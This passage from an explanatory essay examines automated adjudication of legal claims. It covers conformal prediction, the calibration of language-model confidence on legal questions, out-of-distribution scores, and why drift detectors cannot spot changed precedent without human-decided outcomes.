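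The guarantee depends on new claims being exchangeable with the calibration cases. If the legislature amends the deposit statute, or a large landlord starts filing claims in bulk, the new claims no longer resemble those cases, and the guarantee fails without the procedure detecting it.

There is also a catch in what the 90 percent refers to. It covers all cases, including those the machine hands over. A set with both answers can't be wrong, so the errors pile up in the sets with one answer, which are the cases the machine decides. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, give the formula for two possible answers:

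error rate on automated cases = (permitted error rate − share of empty sets) / share of one-answer sets

If a system has a 95 percent guarantee, returns one answer for 20 percent of cases and never returns an empty set, its error rate on the cases it decides is 0.05 / 0.20, or 25 percent. This calculation is exact only for an idealised version of the method that receives each true outcome before the next case arrives, and it needs a correction for systems that are calibrated once. A court should still ask any vendor offering a "95 percent guarantee" whether the figure applies to all cases or only to those the system decides.

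Strict guarantees can also leave few cases that the model can decide. *Nested Conformal Prediction Sets for Classification with Applications to Probation Data* (2021) gives four examples, each with three possible outcomes. With a 95 percent guarantee, none of the four prediction sets narrowed to a single outcome, and two still included all three. With a 70 percent guarantee, two of the four narrowed to a single outcome.

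A prediction set is empty when no answer passes the cut-off. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues treat an empty set as a sign of novelty and a two-answer set as a sign of ambiguity. They take this distinction from an earlier survey, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021). It roughly matches the distinction between escalating a case because it is unfamiliar and escalating it because the model may be wrong. Neither kind of set is a sign that the law needs reconsideration.

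### A vendor's test with current language models

In August 2026, Saka's *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* applied conformal prediction to the European court's cases with much newer models. The question was whether the court found at least one violation, which is simpler than the question in the 2024 study. Saka wanted to test a popular proposal for legal software to combine several mathematical tools for weighing evidence into one engine.

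In this design, a "reader" scores each paragraph of the facts from 0 to 1 for how strongly it suggests a violation, and a formula combines the scores. Saka tried Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as readers. For comparison, he used a basic statistical model that weighs words and word pairs by their frequency.

The combining formulas did not improve prediction. The study measured how often a randomly chosen violation case scored above a randomly chosen case without one, where 0.5 is chance. GPT-5.5 alone got 0.851, Opus alone got 0.830, and a plain average of the word-frequency scores got 0.837. With only 200 cases, half of them violations, these differences are well within the margin of error.

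On the same 200 cases, the language models were badly calibrated. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 16 percentage points for Opus and 21 for GPT-5.5. Both models wrote their probabilities as part of their answers, which has its own problems. Passing their paragraph scores through the combining formulas widened the gap to about 46 points for both.

In one case, domestic courts had rejected an elderly man's paternity claim because it was filed too late, and the European court found a violation. Opus scored the nine paragraphs between 0.56 and 0.97 and gave the whole case 0.70. One of the formulas used the share of training cases that had ended in a violation, 89.8 percent, as its starting point. It therefore counted every paragraph with a score below 0.898 as evidence for the government and gave the case 0.12.

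Saka then built a tuned version that dropped the worst formula, recalibrated the scores, and set separate thresholds for the two answers. The goal was to decide as many cases as possible while keeping the error rate at or below 5 percent. He split the 1,000 cases at random into two halves, one for setting thresholds and one for testing, and repeated this 200 times. On average, the engine decided 14 percent of the cases and got 96.8 percent of those right, so 0.5 percent of all cases received a wrong decision that no human would have reviewed. It sent the other 86 percent to humans, including 96.3 percent of the cases it would have got wrong.

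The language models scored only the sample of 200, so the result on 1,000 cases must come from the word-frequency reader. Of those 1,000 cases, 89.8 percent ended in a violation, so always predicting a violation would be right that often. On 140 cases, that approach would make about 14 mistakes, while the tuned engine made four or five. This is a real improvement, but it covers only a seventh of the docket. The untuned version that Saka uses as his baseline was right on 85.9 percent of the cases it cleared, which is worse than always predicting a violation. Sending a random 86 percent of cases to humans would catch 86 percent of errors, compared with the reported 96.3 percent.

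The paper's preferred safety measure, unreviewed errors as a share of all cases, can also mislead. In the test on 200 cases, adding the combining formulas to Opus cut this share from 7.3 to 4.7 percent, and Saka calls the result safer. But fewer errors got through because the machine decided far fewer cases, about 21 percent instead of 51. Dividing the share of errors by the share of cases decided shows that the selective risk, the error rate among the cases the machine decided, rose from about 14 to 22 percent.

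Saka acknowledges that the engine could not guarantee its error limit for cases without a violation. It exceeded the limit for these cases in 46 percent of the random splits. To show with 95 percent confidence that an error rate is below 5 percent, a tester needs at least 59 correct answers with no mistakes. The whole set contains only about 102 cases without a violation, or about 51 in each half, which is too few even if the engine gets every one right.

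The random splits also make the test easier than real use. Shuffling the cases makes the two halves exchangeable, whereas a court would set its thresholds on past cases and apply them to future ones. Models that learn from old decisions tend to lose accuracy over time. Finally, Saka is affiliated with JudicialMind, a legal AI vendor, and the paper ends by recommending the kind of engine it tested. It is fairly candid for a vendor's paper, since it warns buyers to distrust claims of superior prediction, but an independent group should repeat the main result before a court relies on it.

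### What counts as a right answer

Both studies count an answer as right if it matches the court's decision, and both use statements of fact that the court itself wrote. Santosh and colleagues note that the court often doesn't finalise these statements until it knows the outcome, so they describe the task as classifying past cases rather than predicting new ones. A judge who is about to find a violation may describe a prisoner's cell in more detail than one who is about to reject the complaint, and a model can learn from that difference.

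A router at intake would have to work from the application and the government's reply, which nobody has edited to fit a result. The model would probably be less accurate on such files, but it is harder to guess whether its confidence would also fall. If it did, more cases would go to humans, and the system would be safe but less useful. If confidence stayed high, the system would issue more wrong decisions. Neither study tested this.

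Files from intake would solve that problem, but they wouldn't help the tenant who left no forwarding address. Repeated runs with dropout would presumably give about the same 0.99 as the model's original output, and the conformal set would contain one answer. Chow's rule would automate her case, because the expected cost of doing so is $6, against $60 for a review.

Raising the confidence threshold is a poor way to get her claim to a human reviewer. The state would have to value a wrong judgment at more than 100 times the cost of a review. It would also have to review every claim on which the model is less confident than it is on hers, which is more than 750 of the 1,000 in the table. A better model would apply the 1962 rule with even greater confidence, so the threshold would have to be higher still to catch her claim.

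*Cherry-pick Override* (2026), a paper about language models that evaluate evidence, describes a similar limitation, in which a rule based only on confidence can't detect a problem that doesn't show up in the model's confidence signal. The paper also distinguishes producing a verdict from being entitled to issue it. That distinction applies to the tenant's case, where the machine's answer is correct under current law but the state still has to decide whether a machine should give it.

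Abstention could catch a weak precedent if judges had already begun to resist it. Suppose a third of the state's trial judges had distinguished the 1962 decision. The closed files would then contain both outcomes on similar facts, and a well-calibrated model would assign a probability of about 0.67 to the outcome that the precedent requires, which would send the tenant's claim to a judge. No such disagreement existed before *Brown*. The decisions that Judge Parker listed all went the same way, so a model trained on them would have been confident and would not have abstained.

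## Confidence of language models on legal questions

The classifiers in the 2024 experiments on the European court could only choose from a list of Convention articles. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes its answer as text, so a court can ask it for a confidence figure and allow it to answer that a question is unsettled. Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that both kinds of answer need checking before a router uses them.

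### Four ways to get a confidence figure

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. If the deposit program must answer "tenant" or "landlord", the court can use the probability of "tenant" as a confidence score.

The probability a model assigns to its answer is a poor measure of confidence when the model reasons in writing first, because the reasoning has usually settled the answer and the last token only copies it. *Cherry-pick Override* tested this measure on 279 fact-checking verdicts from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. The probability of the verdict never fell below 0.99998, although at least 57 of the verdicts were wrong according to the dataset's labels.

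The court can instead ask the model to state its confidence as a number. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on three models and found that stated numbers were often slightly better calibrated. But models tend to round their stated confidence. On questions about life expectancy, the six models without special reasoning training gave a multiple of 5 percent about 91 percent of the time. With rounding like this, moving a confidence threshold from 0.91 to 0.94 would barely change which cases reach a judge.

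A third method is to ask the model the same question ten times and count the answers. If eight of them are "tenant", the score is 0.80. This resembles Monte Carlo dropout, except that the randomness comes from sampling tokens instead of disabling parts of the network. It takes about ten times as much computation as asking once, and a model that makes the same mistake every time gets a perfect score.

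These methods can disagree about the same piece of reasoning. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin et al., 2026) compares the decisiveness of a model's wording with several estimates of its internal confidence. The tasks included LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning exercises. Decisiveness correlated at 0.63 with confidence based on token probabilities, but at only 0.10 with agreement across repeated samples. A court that switched from one measure to another might therefore escalate quite different cases.

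In the fourth method, the court adds "undetermined" to the permitted answers and sends a case to a judge whenever the model gives that answer. This method doesn't require a numerical confidence score.

### Expected calibration error

Researchers usually summarise calibration with the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Suppose the deposit model decides 100 claims:

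| Average confidence | Claims | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 20 | 15 | 75% | 15 points |
| 0.80 | 30 | 24 | 80% | 0 points |
| 0.95 | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points |

The ECE is (20 × 15 + 30 × 0 + 50 × 15) / 100, or 10.5 percentage points, usually written 0.105. The model is underconfident in the first row and overconfident in the last. These errors partly cancel in the overall averages, where confidence is 83.5 percent and accuracy is 79 percent. The last row matters most to a court with a threshold of 0.90, because the model would decide those 50 claims and get ten wrong, rather than the two or three implied by its confidence.

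A low ECE doesn't mean the scores rank claims well. A model that gave all 100 claims a confidence of 0.79 would have an ECE of zero.

### Logic puzzles from the law school test

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. Across all of them, the models stated an average confidence of 88 percent and were right 79 percent of the time. One set came from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Its questions are logic puzzles, such as scheduling student reports over three days under a list of conditions, so they test reasoning without testing any law. These are the results for six of the models:

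| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 98% | 0.01 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 100% | 0.05 |
| o3 | 97% | 82% | 0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45% | 71% | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o | 36% | 86% | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 89% | 0.57 |

Llama 3.1 8B got a third of the puzzles right but was more confident than o3, which got nearly all of them right. Gemini had an excellent ECE, but a model that states 98 percent confidence on every question will be well calibrated on questions it nearly always gets right. These puzzles therefore can't show whether Gemini's confidence would fall on questions it gets wrong. Across the study, models were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones.

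The LSAT figures cover only the 86 of 230 puzzles for which every model gave a usable reply. Across the whole study, the researchers also dropped 54 replies in which a model hedged with phrases such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because they had no rule for scoring them. Dropping them was reasonable for measuring calibration, but a router could treat such a reply as a reason to send the case to a human adjudicator.

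### Confident errors in contract law

Early language models, now long out of date, did very badly on factual questions about case law. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked specific questions about randomly chosen US federal cases. GPT-4 answered falsely 58 percent of the time and Llama 2 did so 88 percent of the time.

In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) tested newer systems on a different skill: applying Indian contract law to 60 short sets of facts. They used the consumer versions of ChatGPT (running GPT-5.2), Perplexity and Meta AI. They prompted each system to act as a judge of India's Supreme Court, give a definitive verdict and rate its confidence from 1 to 10.

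ChatGPT got 53 cases right, Perplexity 46 and Meta AI 41. The paper's main measure is the "high-confidence error rate", the share of all cases in which the model gave a wrong verdict with a confidence of at least 9. This was 6.7 percent for ChatGPT, 15.0 percent for Perplexity and 31.7 percent for Meta AI. Meta AI rated all 19 of its errors 9 or 10, so sending every case rated below 9 to a human would have caught none of them. ChatGPT rated four of its seven errors that highly.

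John and colleagues note that the high-confidence error rate is not a conventional measure of calibration. A system that rated every answer 9 and got 90 percent right would be perfectly calibrated, yet its rate would be 10 percent. A system that rated every answer 5 would have a rate of zero, however many mistakes it made. They also acknowledge that prompting a model to give a definitive verdict as a Supreme Court judge may have raised its ratings.

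The last ten cases concerned a 2018 amendment that made it easier to get a court order enforcing a contract. The paper suggests that systems make mistakes on these cases because old judgments greatly outnumber sources on the new rule. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak because each system got only one fewer case right in this group than in the previous ten.

The paper also reports a survey of 380 Indian law students. Those who had come across invented citations several times rated their own checking of AI output at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who never had. The survey didn't give students any AI answers to assess, so it can't show whether they would notice an error stated confidently.

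### Different answers to the same question

A confidence score is hard to interpret if the model's answer changes when someone asks again. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) repeatedly asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 the same 500 questions drawn from real disputes. All three sometimes named different winners for the same question, even with the randomness setting at zero.

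A model's verdicts can also depend on which company hosts it. *Cherry-pick Override* sent the same fact-checking prompts to gpt-oss-120b through two hosting services and got the same verdict on only 217 of 279 claims, or 78 percent. This is one model on a task outside law, but a court that changed hosts would be wise to set its thresholds again. A litigant who lost would also have a fair complaint if the same model on the other host would have ruled for her.

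### Allowing the answer "undetermined"

A trial court can't refuse to decide because the evidence conflicts. It must apply the burden of proof and rule against one side. An automated adjudicator could still answer "undetermined" to send the case to a judge, provided the model gives that answer when it should.

*Cherry-pick Override* (June 2026) tested the confidence of language models in fact-checking. Each model read a claim and evidence collected by human annotators, then chose "supports", "refutes", "conflicting" or "not enough evidence". One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about lung patients who wear N95 masks for long periods. The dataset's label was "conflicting", but a panel of three models returned "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96.

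On 150 claims labeled "conflicting", Mistral Small 4 chose a side 21 percent of the time, GPT-5.6 Terra 29 percent, Claude Sonnet 5 30 percent and gpt-oss-120b 48 percent. The four models chose a side on 9 to 29 percent of 35 claims that lacked evidence. The prompt included a detailed description of when to answer "conflicting", three examples and an instruction not to force such claims into a verdict. With a shorter prompt that only listed the four answers and briefly explained each, the models chose a side on about 59 to 64 percent of the conflicting claims.

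The models could often identify conflicting evidence when asked about it directly. In a separate conversation, the researcher asked whether the evidence contained material support for both sides. GPT-5.6 Terra answered yes for 29 of the 44 conflicting claims on which it had chosen a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so for 28 of 45. The other two models failed a validity check on this test. A court might therefore learn more by separately asking a model whether the authorities disagree on a point than by waiting for it to return "undetermined" as its verdict.

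Making GPT-5.6 Terra list the evidence for each side before deciding helped somewhat, cutting its rate from 29 to 18 percent. But the share of one-sided claims it labeled as conflicting rose from 9 to 20 percent, and in a court, judges would have to read those extra cases.

The labels may be unreliable, because when two people reviewed 20 of the claims, they never both considered the same claim conflicting. The study therefore measures how often models depart from one dataset's labels, and the true rate of unjustified verdicts could be higher or lower.

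### Whether longer reasoning helps

Many recent models write out long reasoning before they answer, and users can often choose how much. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, found that more reasoning made Gemini 2.5 Flash more overconfident. The model read statements from UN climate reports and predicted how confident the reports' expert authors were in each one. Its ratings were 6 percent too high without reasoning and 21 percent too high with up to 384 tokens of reasoning. Accuracy rose from 42 to 45 percent with a little reasoning, fell to 36 percent at 768 tokens, and returned to 42 percent with the largest allowance.

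Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked nine reasoning models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to estimate population statistics, such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes. The models also gave a range that should contain the true figure 95 percent of the time, but the ranges contained it only 9 to 44 percent of the time. The models ran at up to three levels of reasoning effort, and more effort did not consistently make the ranges contain the true figure more or less often. Using a bigger model helped more, and conformal prediction brought the rate close to 95 percent in most cases.

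The opposing evidence comes mainly from comparing different models. In the study by Michael and colleagues, five reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.04 on life expectancy questions, compared with 0.15 for six ordinary chat models. On the LSAT puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 had an ECE of 0.05 and its non-reasoning relative DeepSeek-V3 had 0.32. But R1 also solved 95 percent of the puzzles and V3 only 35 percent, which may explain much of the difference in ECE.

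These findings are compatible because training a model to reason differs from giving the same model more time to reason. None of the three studies varied reasoning length on legal questions, so a court would have to test its own model at the length it plans to use.

Hesitant wording in a model's reasoning, such as "wait, let me check that again", doesn't reliably show a judge that the model is less sure of its answer either. Gani and colleagues compared a Llama model with a version trained on long reasoning about mathematics and science. On graduate-level science questions, the trained version's wording scored 0.46 for decisiveness on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.80 for the original model, but its confidence based on token probabilities was slightly higher.

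### Three statements a model might make

The statement "I may be wrong" is about the model's own answer, and it fits the deposit claim with the dark photographs. Calibration studies test this statement, and the audit of contract law tests it more roughly.

A model's low confidence is different from unsettled law. If a third of the state's judges had refused to follow the 1962 decision, lawyers would disagree about the case of the tenant with no forwarding address, and a model could be 99 percent sure that the judges were divided. A confidence score of 0.60 alone doesn't show a router whether the photographs are dark or the courts are split.

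The climate study tested something similar for scientists, and the fact-checking study for conflicting evidence. For law, the contract audit contains one suitable question, whether the 2018 amendment applies to contracts made before it. India's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that it does not, but withdrew that judgment in 2024, and John and colleagues treat the question as still open. Meta AI presented the answer as settled and rated its confidence 10 out of 10. This is a single example, and the prompt demanded a definitive verdict. The paper also refers elsewhere to the amendment's "prospective nature", as if the answer were settled.

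When every judge still follows the 1962 rule, the tenant needs a model to flag that the settled answer should change. None of these studies tested whether models can do this, and recognising that a court has already overruled a decision is a different task. A researcher could give a model a set of old rules, some of which courts later abandoned, and ask which ones deserved reconsideration at the time. But a current model would pick *Plessy* because its training data covers *Brown*. The test would need either a model trained only on texts from before the change or rules that courts have not yet reconsidered, and the second option might take decades to produce results.

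## Detecting unfamiliar cases and detecting changed law

Confidence scores address the risk of error, but unfamiliar cases, such as the deposit paid in gold coins, need a different tool. Out-of-distribution detection flags inputs that do not resemble the training data. Drift detectors, a related set of tools, monitor a stream of cases for changes over time. Neither can identify a precedent that should be overturned from the facts of a case alone.

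### From a case file to a vector

To compare two deposit claims, a detector first converts each file into a vector, which is a list of numbers. A language model splits the file into tokens and computes a vector for each one that reflects its meaning in context. Texts on similar subjects tend to get similar vectors. The detector then usually averages the token vectors, so a file of any length becomes one vector of perhaps several hundred numbers.

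Averaging a file's token vectors can erase whatever was unusual about the file. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two-token texts in which each token's vector has two numbers. The familiar texts have one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1). The unfamiliar texts have one token near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). No unfamiliar token is close to a familiar one, yet both kinds of text average to about (0, 0). In a deposit file of 6,000 tokens, the twenty or so that mention gold coins would contribute about a third of one percent of the average.

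### Four scores for unfamiliarity

Researchers introduced the following four scores between 2016 and 2022 and tested them mostly on small photographs. For each score, the court sets a cut-off, usually so that 95 percent of ordinary claims pass. The other 5 percent are false alarms, so a court with 10,000 ordinary claims a year would send 500 of them to judges.

**Class probability.** Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, used top class probability, the largest that the model gives to any answer:

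score = max P(y | x)

Given a case file, a model can assign a confidence value to each possible answer, such as "tenant wins". Models tended to be less confident on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, but the confidence values themselves were misleading. For example, a model trained to read handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91 percent on random noise.

**Mahalanobis distance.** Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measured how far an input's vector lies from the average vector of each class in the training data:

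distance² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

In this formula, z is the new file's vector and μ is the average vector of past files with one outcome. The matrix Σ records how much past files vary around their averages, and in which directions. The formula measures how far the file is from the average, relative to the usual variation. The detector computes this for every outcome and keeps the smallest result.

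Suppose deposit files had vectors of only two numbers. Files in which the tenant won average (3, 1), and files in which the landlord won average (9, 1). In both groups, the first number has a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 2 and the second has one of 0.5, and the two vary independently. The calculation then reduces to dividing each difference by its standard deviation, squaring the results and adding them. For a new file at (4, 3):

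- distance² to "tenant won" = (1 / 2)² + (2 / 0.5)² = 0.25 + 16 = 16.25
- distance² to "landlord won" = (−5 / 2)² + (2 / 0.5)² = 6.25 + 16 = 22.25

The smaller value is 16.25. If past files follow a bell curve around their averages, 95 percent of them have a squared distance below about 6, so the detector flags this file. Another file at (5, 2) is the same straight-line distance from (3, 1), but its squared Mahalanobis distance is 1 + 4 = 5, so it passes. Most of its difference is in the first number, which varies a lot among ordinary claims.

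**Nearest neighbours.** Past files may not follow a bell curve. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, dropped that assumption and measured the distance to the k-th most similar training example, after scaling every vector to the same length:

score = −‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

With k set to 50, the value used in one image test, the court would measure the distance from the new file to the fiftieth most similar of its 40,000 closed deposit files. A large distance means that fewer than fifty past files were close to the new one.

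**Energy.** Before a classifier reports probabilities, it computes a raw score f for each answer. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, combined these raw scores into one number:

E(x) = −log(e^f₁ + e^f₂ + …)

High energy suggests an unfamiliar input. Suppose one deposit claim has raw scores of 10 for the tenant and 6 for the landlord, and another has 3 and −1. The probabilities depend only on the gap between the two scores, which is 4 in both claims, so the tenant gets 0.98 each time. But the energies are about −10 and −3, which suggests that the second file contains much less of what the model usually responds to. Liu and colleagues give a real example of two images, one familiar and one unfamiliar, where the model's confidence was 1.0 and 0.99 but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

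### Results on text

Court files resemble one another in vocabulary and form, which makes unfamiliar cases hard to detect with these scores. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that similar data are difficult to separate. When they trained a part-of-speech tagger on newspaper text, its confidence was higher for a newspaper word than for a blog word only 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

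Hofmann and colleagues ran a similar test in 2026 with a language model trained to summarise BBC news. They set each cut-off so that 95 percent of BBC articles passed, then counted how many texts from other sources also passed. Mahalanobis distance, computed on the averaged vectors, let through 2 percent of Reddit posts but 92 percent of articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The nearest-neighbour score let through 51 percent of the Reddit posts and 99 percent of the news articles. Passing 95 percent of texts at random would have worked about as well on the news articles.

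Sun and colleagues found that nearest neighbours worked better than Mahalanobis distance on images. The opposite was true on BBC news, which suggests that a court shouldn't choose a score based on how well it works on images.

The paper's method, AP-OOD, replaces the average with learned weights, so a few informative tokens can count for more. In tests that did not use court files, it missed 13 percent of the news articles, a large improvement. On a translation task, it still missed 70 percent of unfamiliar texts, compared with 77 percent for the best earlier method.

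Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better scores can't fix the underlying problem. A classifier learns only what it needs to separate the answers in its training data. They trained one on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Its training hadn't required it to tell cats from dogs, so the dogs' vectors overlapped with the cats', and Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar pictures barely better than chance.

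The deposit model has the same weakness. It was trained to predict who wins, so if the form of payment never affected the result in 40,000 files, nothing in training led the model to represent it. A claim involving gold coins may then get nearly the same vector as one involving a bank transfer. A general-purpose language model, trained on far more varied text, would probably represent the coins. Li and colleagues agree that broad pretraining helps, although even the largest image model they tested confused some unfamiliar pictures with familiar ones.

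They also tested the uncertainty scores on text, using a language model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. With the cut-off at 95 percent, the scores missed more than 92 percent of the items from each of two other datasets, again close to random. One of those datasets uses the same task with different sentences, so the model may have answered many of its items correctly, in which case missing them would do little harm.

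Collecting more ordinary files may even make some detectors worse. BALD, the measure that compares repeated runs of the model, estimates the model's uncertainty about what it has learned. As the training data grow, that uncertainty shrinks for every input, including unfamiliar ones. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, this kind of detector performed worse with more training data.

### Two ways a docket can change

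All these scores concern one file at a time. To describe a change in a whole docket, let x stand for the facts of a case and y for its outcome. The probability of getting a case with facts x and outcome y is:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

The first factor, P(x), is how common those facts are among the cases filed. The second, P(y | x), is the chance of each outcome given those facts.

Covariate shift is a change in the mix of cases filed. After a flood, the share of deposit claims that concern water damage might rise from 2 to 30 percent, while a tenant with the same facts is as likely to win as before. Concept drift is a change in how likely each outcome is, given the facts of a case. If the state's supreme court overrules its 1962 decision, tenants who left no forwarding address start winning, although just as many of them file as before.

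*Towards Computational Performance Engineering for Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection* (2023) uses "concept drift" more broadly, for any change in P(x, y), which would include the flood. The narrower meaning is more useful in law because it separates changes in the disputes people bring from changes in how courts decide them.

### A thousand identical claims

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 claims against school boards, the facts are identical. In each, the board turned a Black child away from the nearest public school because of her race and sent her to a separate school of equal quality. Families file 500 claims before a supreme court overrules the precedent that allows this, and 500 after. The ruling raises a family's chance of winning from 5 to 95 percent. The model was trained on earlier cases and never updated.

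| | Before the overruling | After the overruling |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 500 | 500 |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Model's confidence that the board wins | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Claims the family should win | 25 | 475 |
| Model's error rate | 5% | 95% |

The distance of 1.2 is invented, but it must be the same in both columns, because a detector that uses only the facts computes a score s(x), and x is the same in all 1,000 claims. This holds for the four scores above and for any other function of x.

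Real claims vary, but the argument still works if the mix of facts stays the same. Then P(x) doesn't change, so the scores have the same distribution in both periods. Any comparison of the two batches of 500 would show only chance differences. A program would need outcomes to detect any change.

Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, confirmed this on 1.37 million loans from the lending platform Lending Club. He ran four monitors that work without loan outcomes, tracking the borrowers' characteristics and the model's scores, confidence and spread of predictions. When he changed the outcomes but left the borrowers' data alone, all four monitors necessarily moved by exactly zero in every period, because neither the model nor its inputs had changed. The experiment checks the logic and, as Solozobov acknowledges, does not reveal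 a weakness that a better monitor could remove.

Some methods, such as the one proposed in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017), are meant to track P(y | x) indirectly from unlabelled data. These methods can work only when the inputs change along with the outcomes. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) notes that detectors without labels generally rely on the assumption that the two often change together.

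This assumption is plausible for some legal changes. After a famous overruling, lawyers would bring claims that used to be hopeless, and the mix of cases would shift. A monitor of P(x) might then raise an alarm, but only because the overruling had changed what lawyers filed.

### Detectors that use outcomes

Most drift detectors track a model's errors, according to *STUDD* (2021). They compare the error rate in a recent window of cases with the rate in an earlier reference window, and raise an alarm when the gap is too large to be chance.

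The court can count the model's errors over a window of the last 50 claims with known outcomes. While the old precedent stands, the model gets 5 percent wrong, or 2.5 errors per window on average. If the court sets the alarm at eight errors and the law stays the same, a window reaches eight by chance only about three times in a thousand. After the overruling, the model is wrong about nearly every new outcome, so the count reaches eight after about seven new judgments.

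The alarm is much slower to detect small changes. Suppose a court creates a new distinction that reverses the outcome in one claim out of ten. The error rate rises from 5 to 14 percent, or about seven errors per window, just below the alarm level. Lowering the alarm level to six would produce more than ten times as many false alarms.

Waiting for outcomes usually takes longer than the statistical analysis. Solozobov reports that it takes 30 to 180 days to learn whether a fraud model's decision was right, and 12 to 36 months for a consumer credit model's. A legal outcome can also change on appeal, as it did in *Brown* after almost three years.

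When an automated adjudicator decides a claim, its own output becomes the outcome on file. Lenders don't have this problem in the same form, because a borrower repays or defaults whatever the model predicted. If the adjudicator decided all 500 claims after the overruling, it would rule for the board every time, and the record would show 500 correct predictions. Appeals might correct some of these rulings, if the families could afford to appeal.

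The court therefore needs outcomes from claims that a human decides without relying on the machine's answer. It could send one in fifty claims, chosen at random, to a judge. The alarm needs about seven judgments, so it would go off after roughly 350 claims, even if the judges decided their share immediately. By then the machine would have wrongly rejected more than 300 families. Sending one claim in five to a judge would cut that number to about 27, but judges would decide ten times as large a share of the docket.

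Monitors that use outcomes can also miss changes. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) describes shifts that do not affect the strangeness scores of conformal prediction, even though those scores use each case's true outcome. In its example, typical inputs and typical outcomes move together in the proportion the model predicts. Similarly, if rents and deposits doubled and awards rose in step, the files would look different but the model's errors would not increase. To detect both unfamiliar cases and changed law, a court would have to run one monitor on the facts and another on the outcomes.

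### Enacted change and judicial change

A court would probably learn of a major overruling without a drift detector, because the decision is public, and a clerk could suspend the model for the affected claims the same afternoon. Drift detectors would be more useful for changes that are easy to miss, such as a series of appeal decisions that each narrow a rule slightly and that nobody has marked as important.

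Legislation is easier to handle because the legislature publishes a statute's text and effective date in advance. The operator can stop using the model for affected claims from that date, or retrain it. This would come up often. *NitiBench+* (2026) compared the statutes cited in 156,650 Thai court decisions with the versions in force on 1 September 2026 and found that 50.7 percent of the decisions cited law that had since changed. Many amendments are minor, so far fewer than half of those cases would come out differently today.

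Telling the model about an amendment may not be enough. *TW-LegalBench* (2026), a test of language models on Taiwanese law, describes an earlier benchmark of statutory amendments in which leading models fell back on outdated concepts from their training data. Of the 53 legal benchmarks that *NitiBench+* examined, only nine recorded which version of a statute an answer relied on, and none graded models on using the right version.

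Judicial change is different because a court makes it while deciding a case. The supreme court can't overrule the 1962 decision about forwarding addresses until a tenant's claim reaches it. Suppose the routing rule escalates claims only after a drift detector raises an alarm. The automated adjudicator applies the 1962 rule to every tenant, so every tenant loses and the recorded outcomes always match the model's predictions. The detector never raises an alarm, so no claim is escalated and the supreme court never gets a chance to change the rule.

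Random audits by trial judges would work well after an overruling but would not break this circle, because trial judges have to follow the 1962 decision too. An audit could help only if the judge were asked a second question, such as whether the rule still makes sense for landlords who have the tenant's phone number, and some of the cases then went to the supreme court.

P(y | x) describes how courts decide cases with given facts, so even an accurate measurement of it doesn't show how they ought to decide them. Deciding which tenant's claim should reach the supreme court requires a different kind of evidence. A defender of the detector could fairly reply that it was never meant to decide what the law should be, and a court would still want one to catch errors after the law has changed.

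### New facts under ordinary law

Some cases, like the suit over the macaque's photographs, have new facts but need no new law. Suppose two delivery drones collide above a street, the debris breaks the windscreen of a parked car, and the car's owner sues both operators. An automated adjudicator trained on road accidents has no similar files, so a good out-of-distribution score would be extreme.

A judge might need only the ordinary law of negligence. The judge would ask whether each operator owed the car's owner a duty of care, whether it failed to take reasonable care, and whether that failure caused the damage. The answers would depend on evidence about flight paths and maintenance, which may be difficult to evaluate, but the legal questions would be the same as for two vans.

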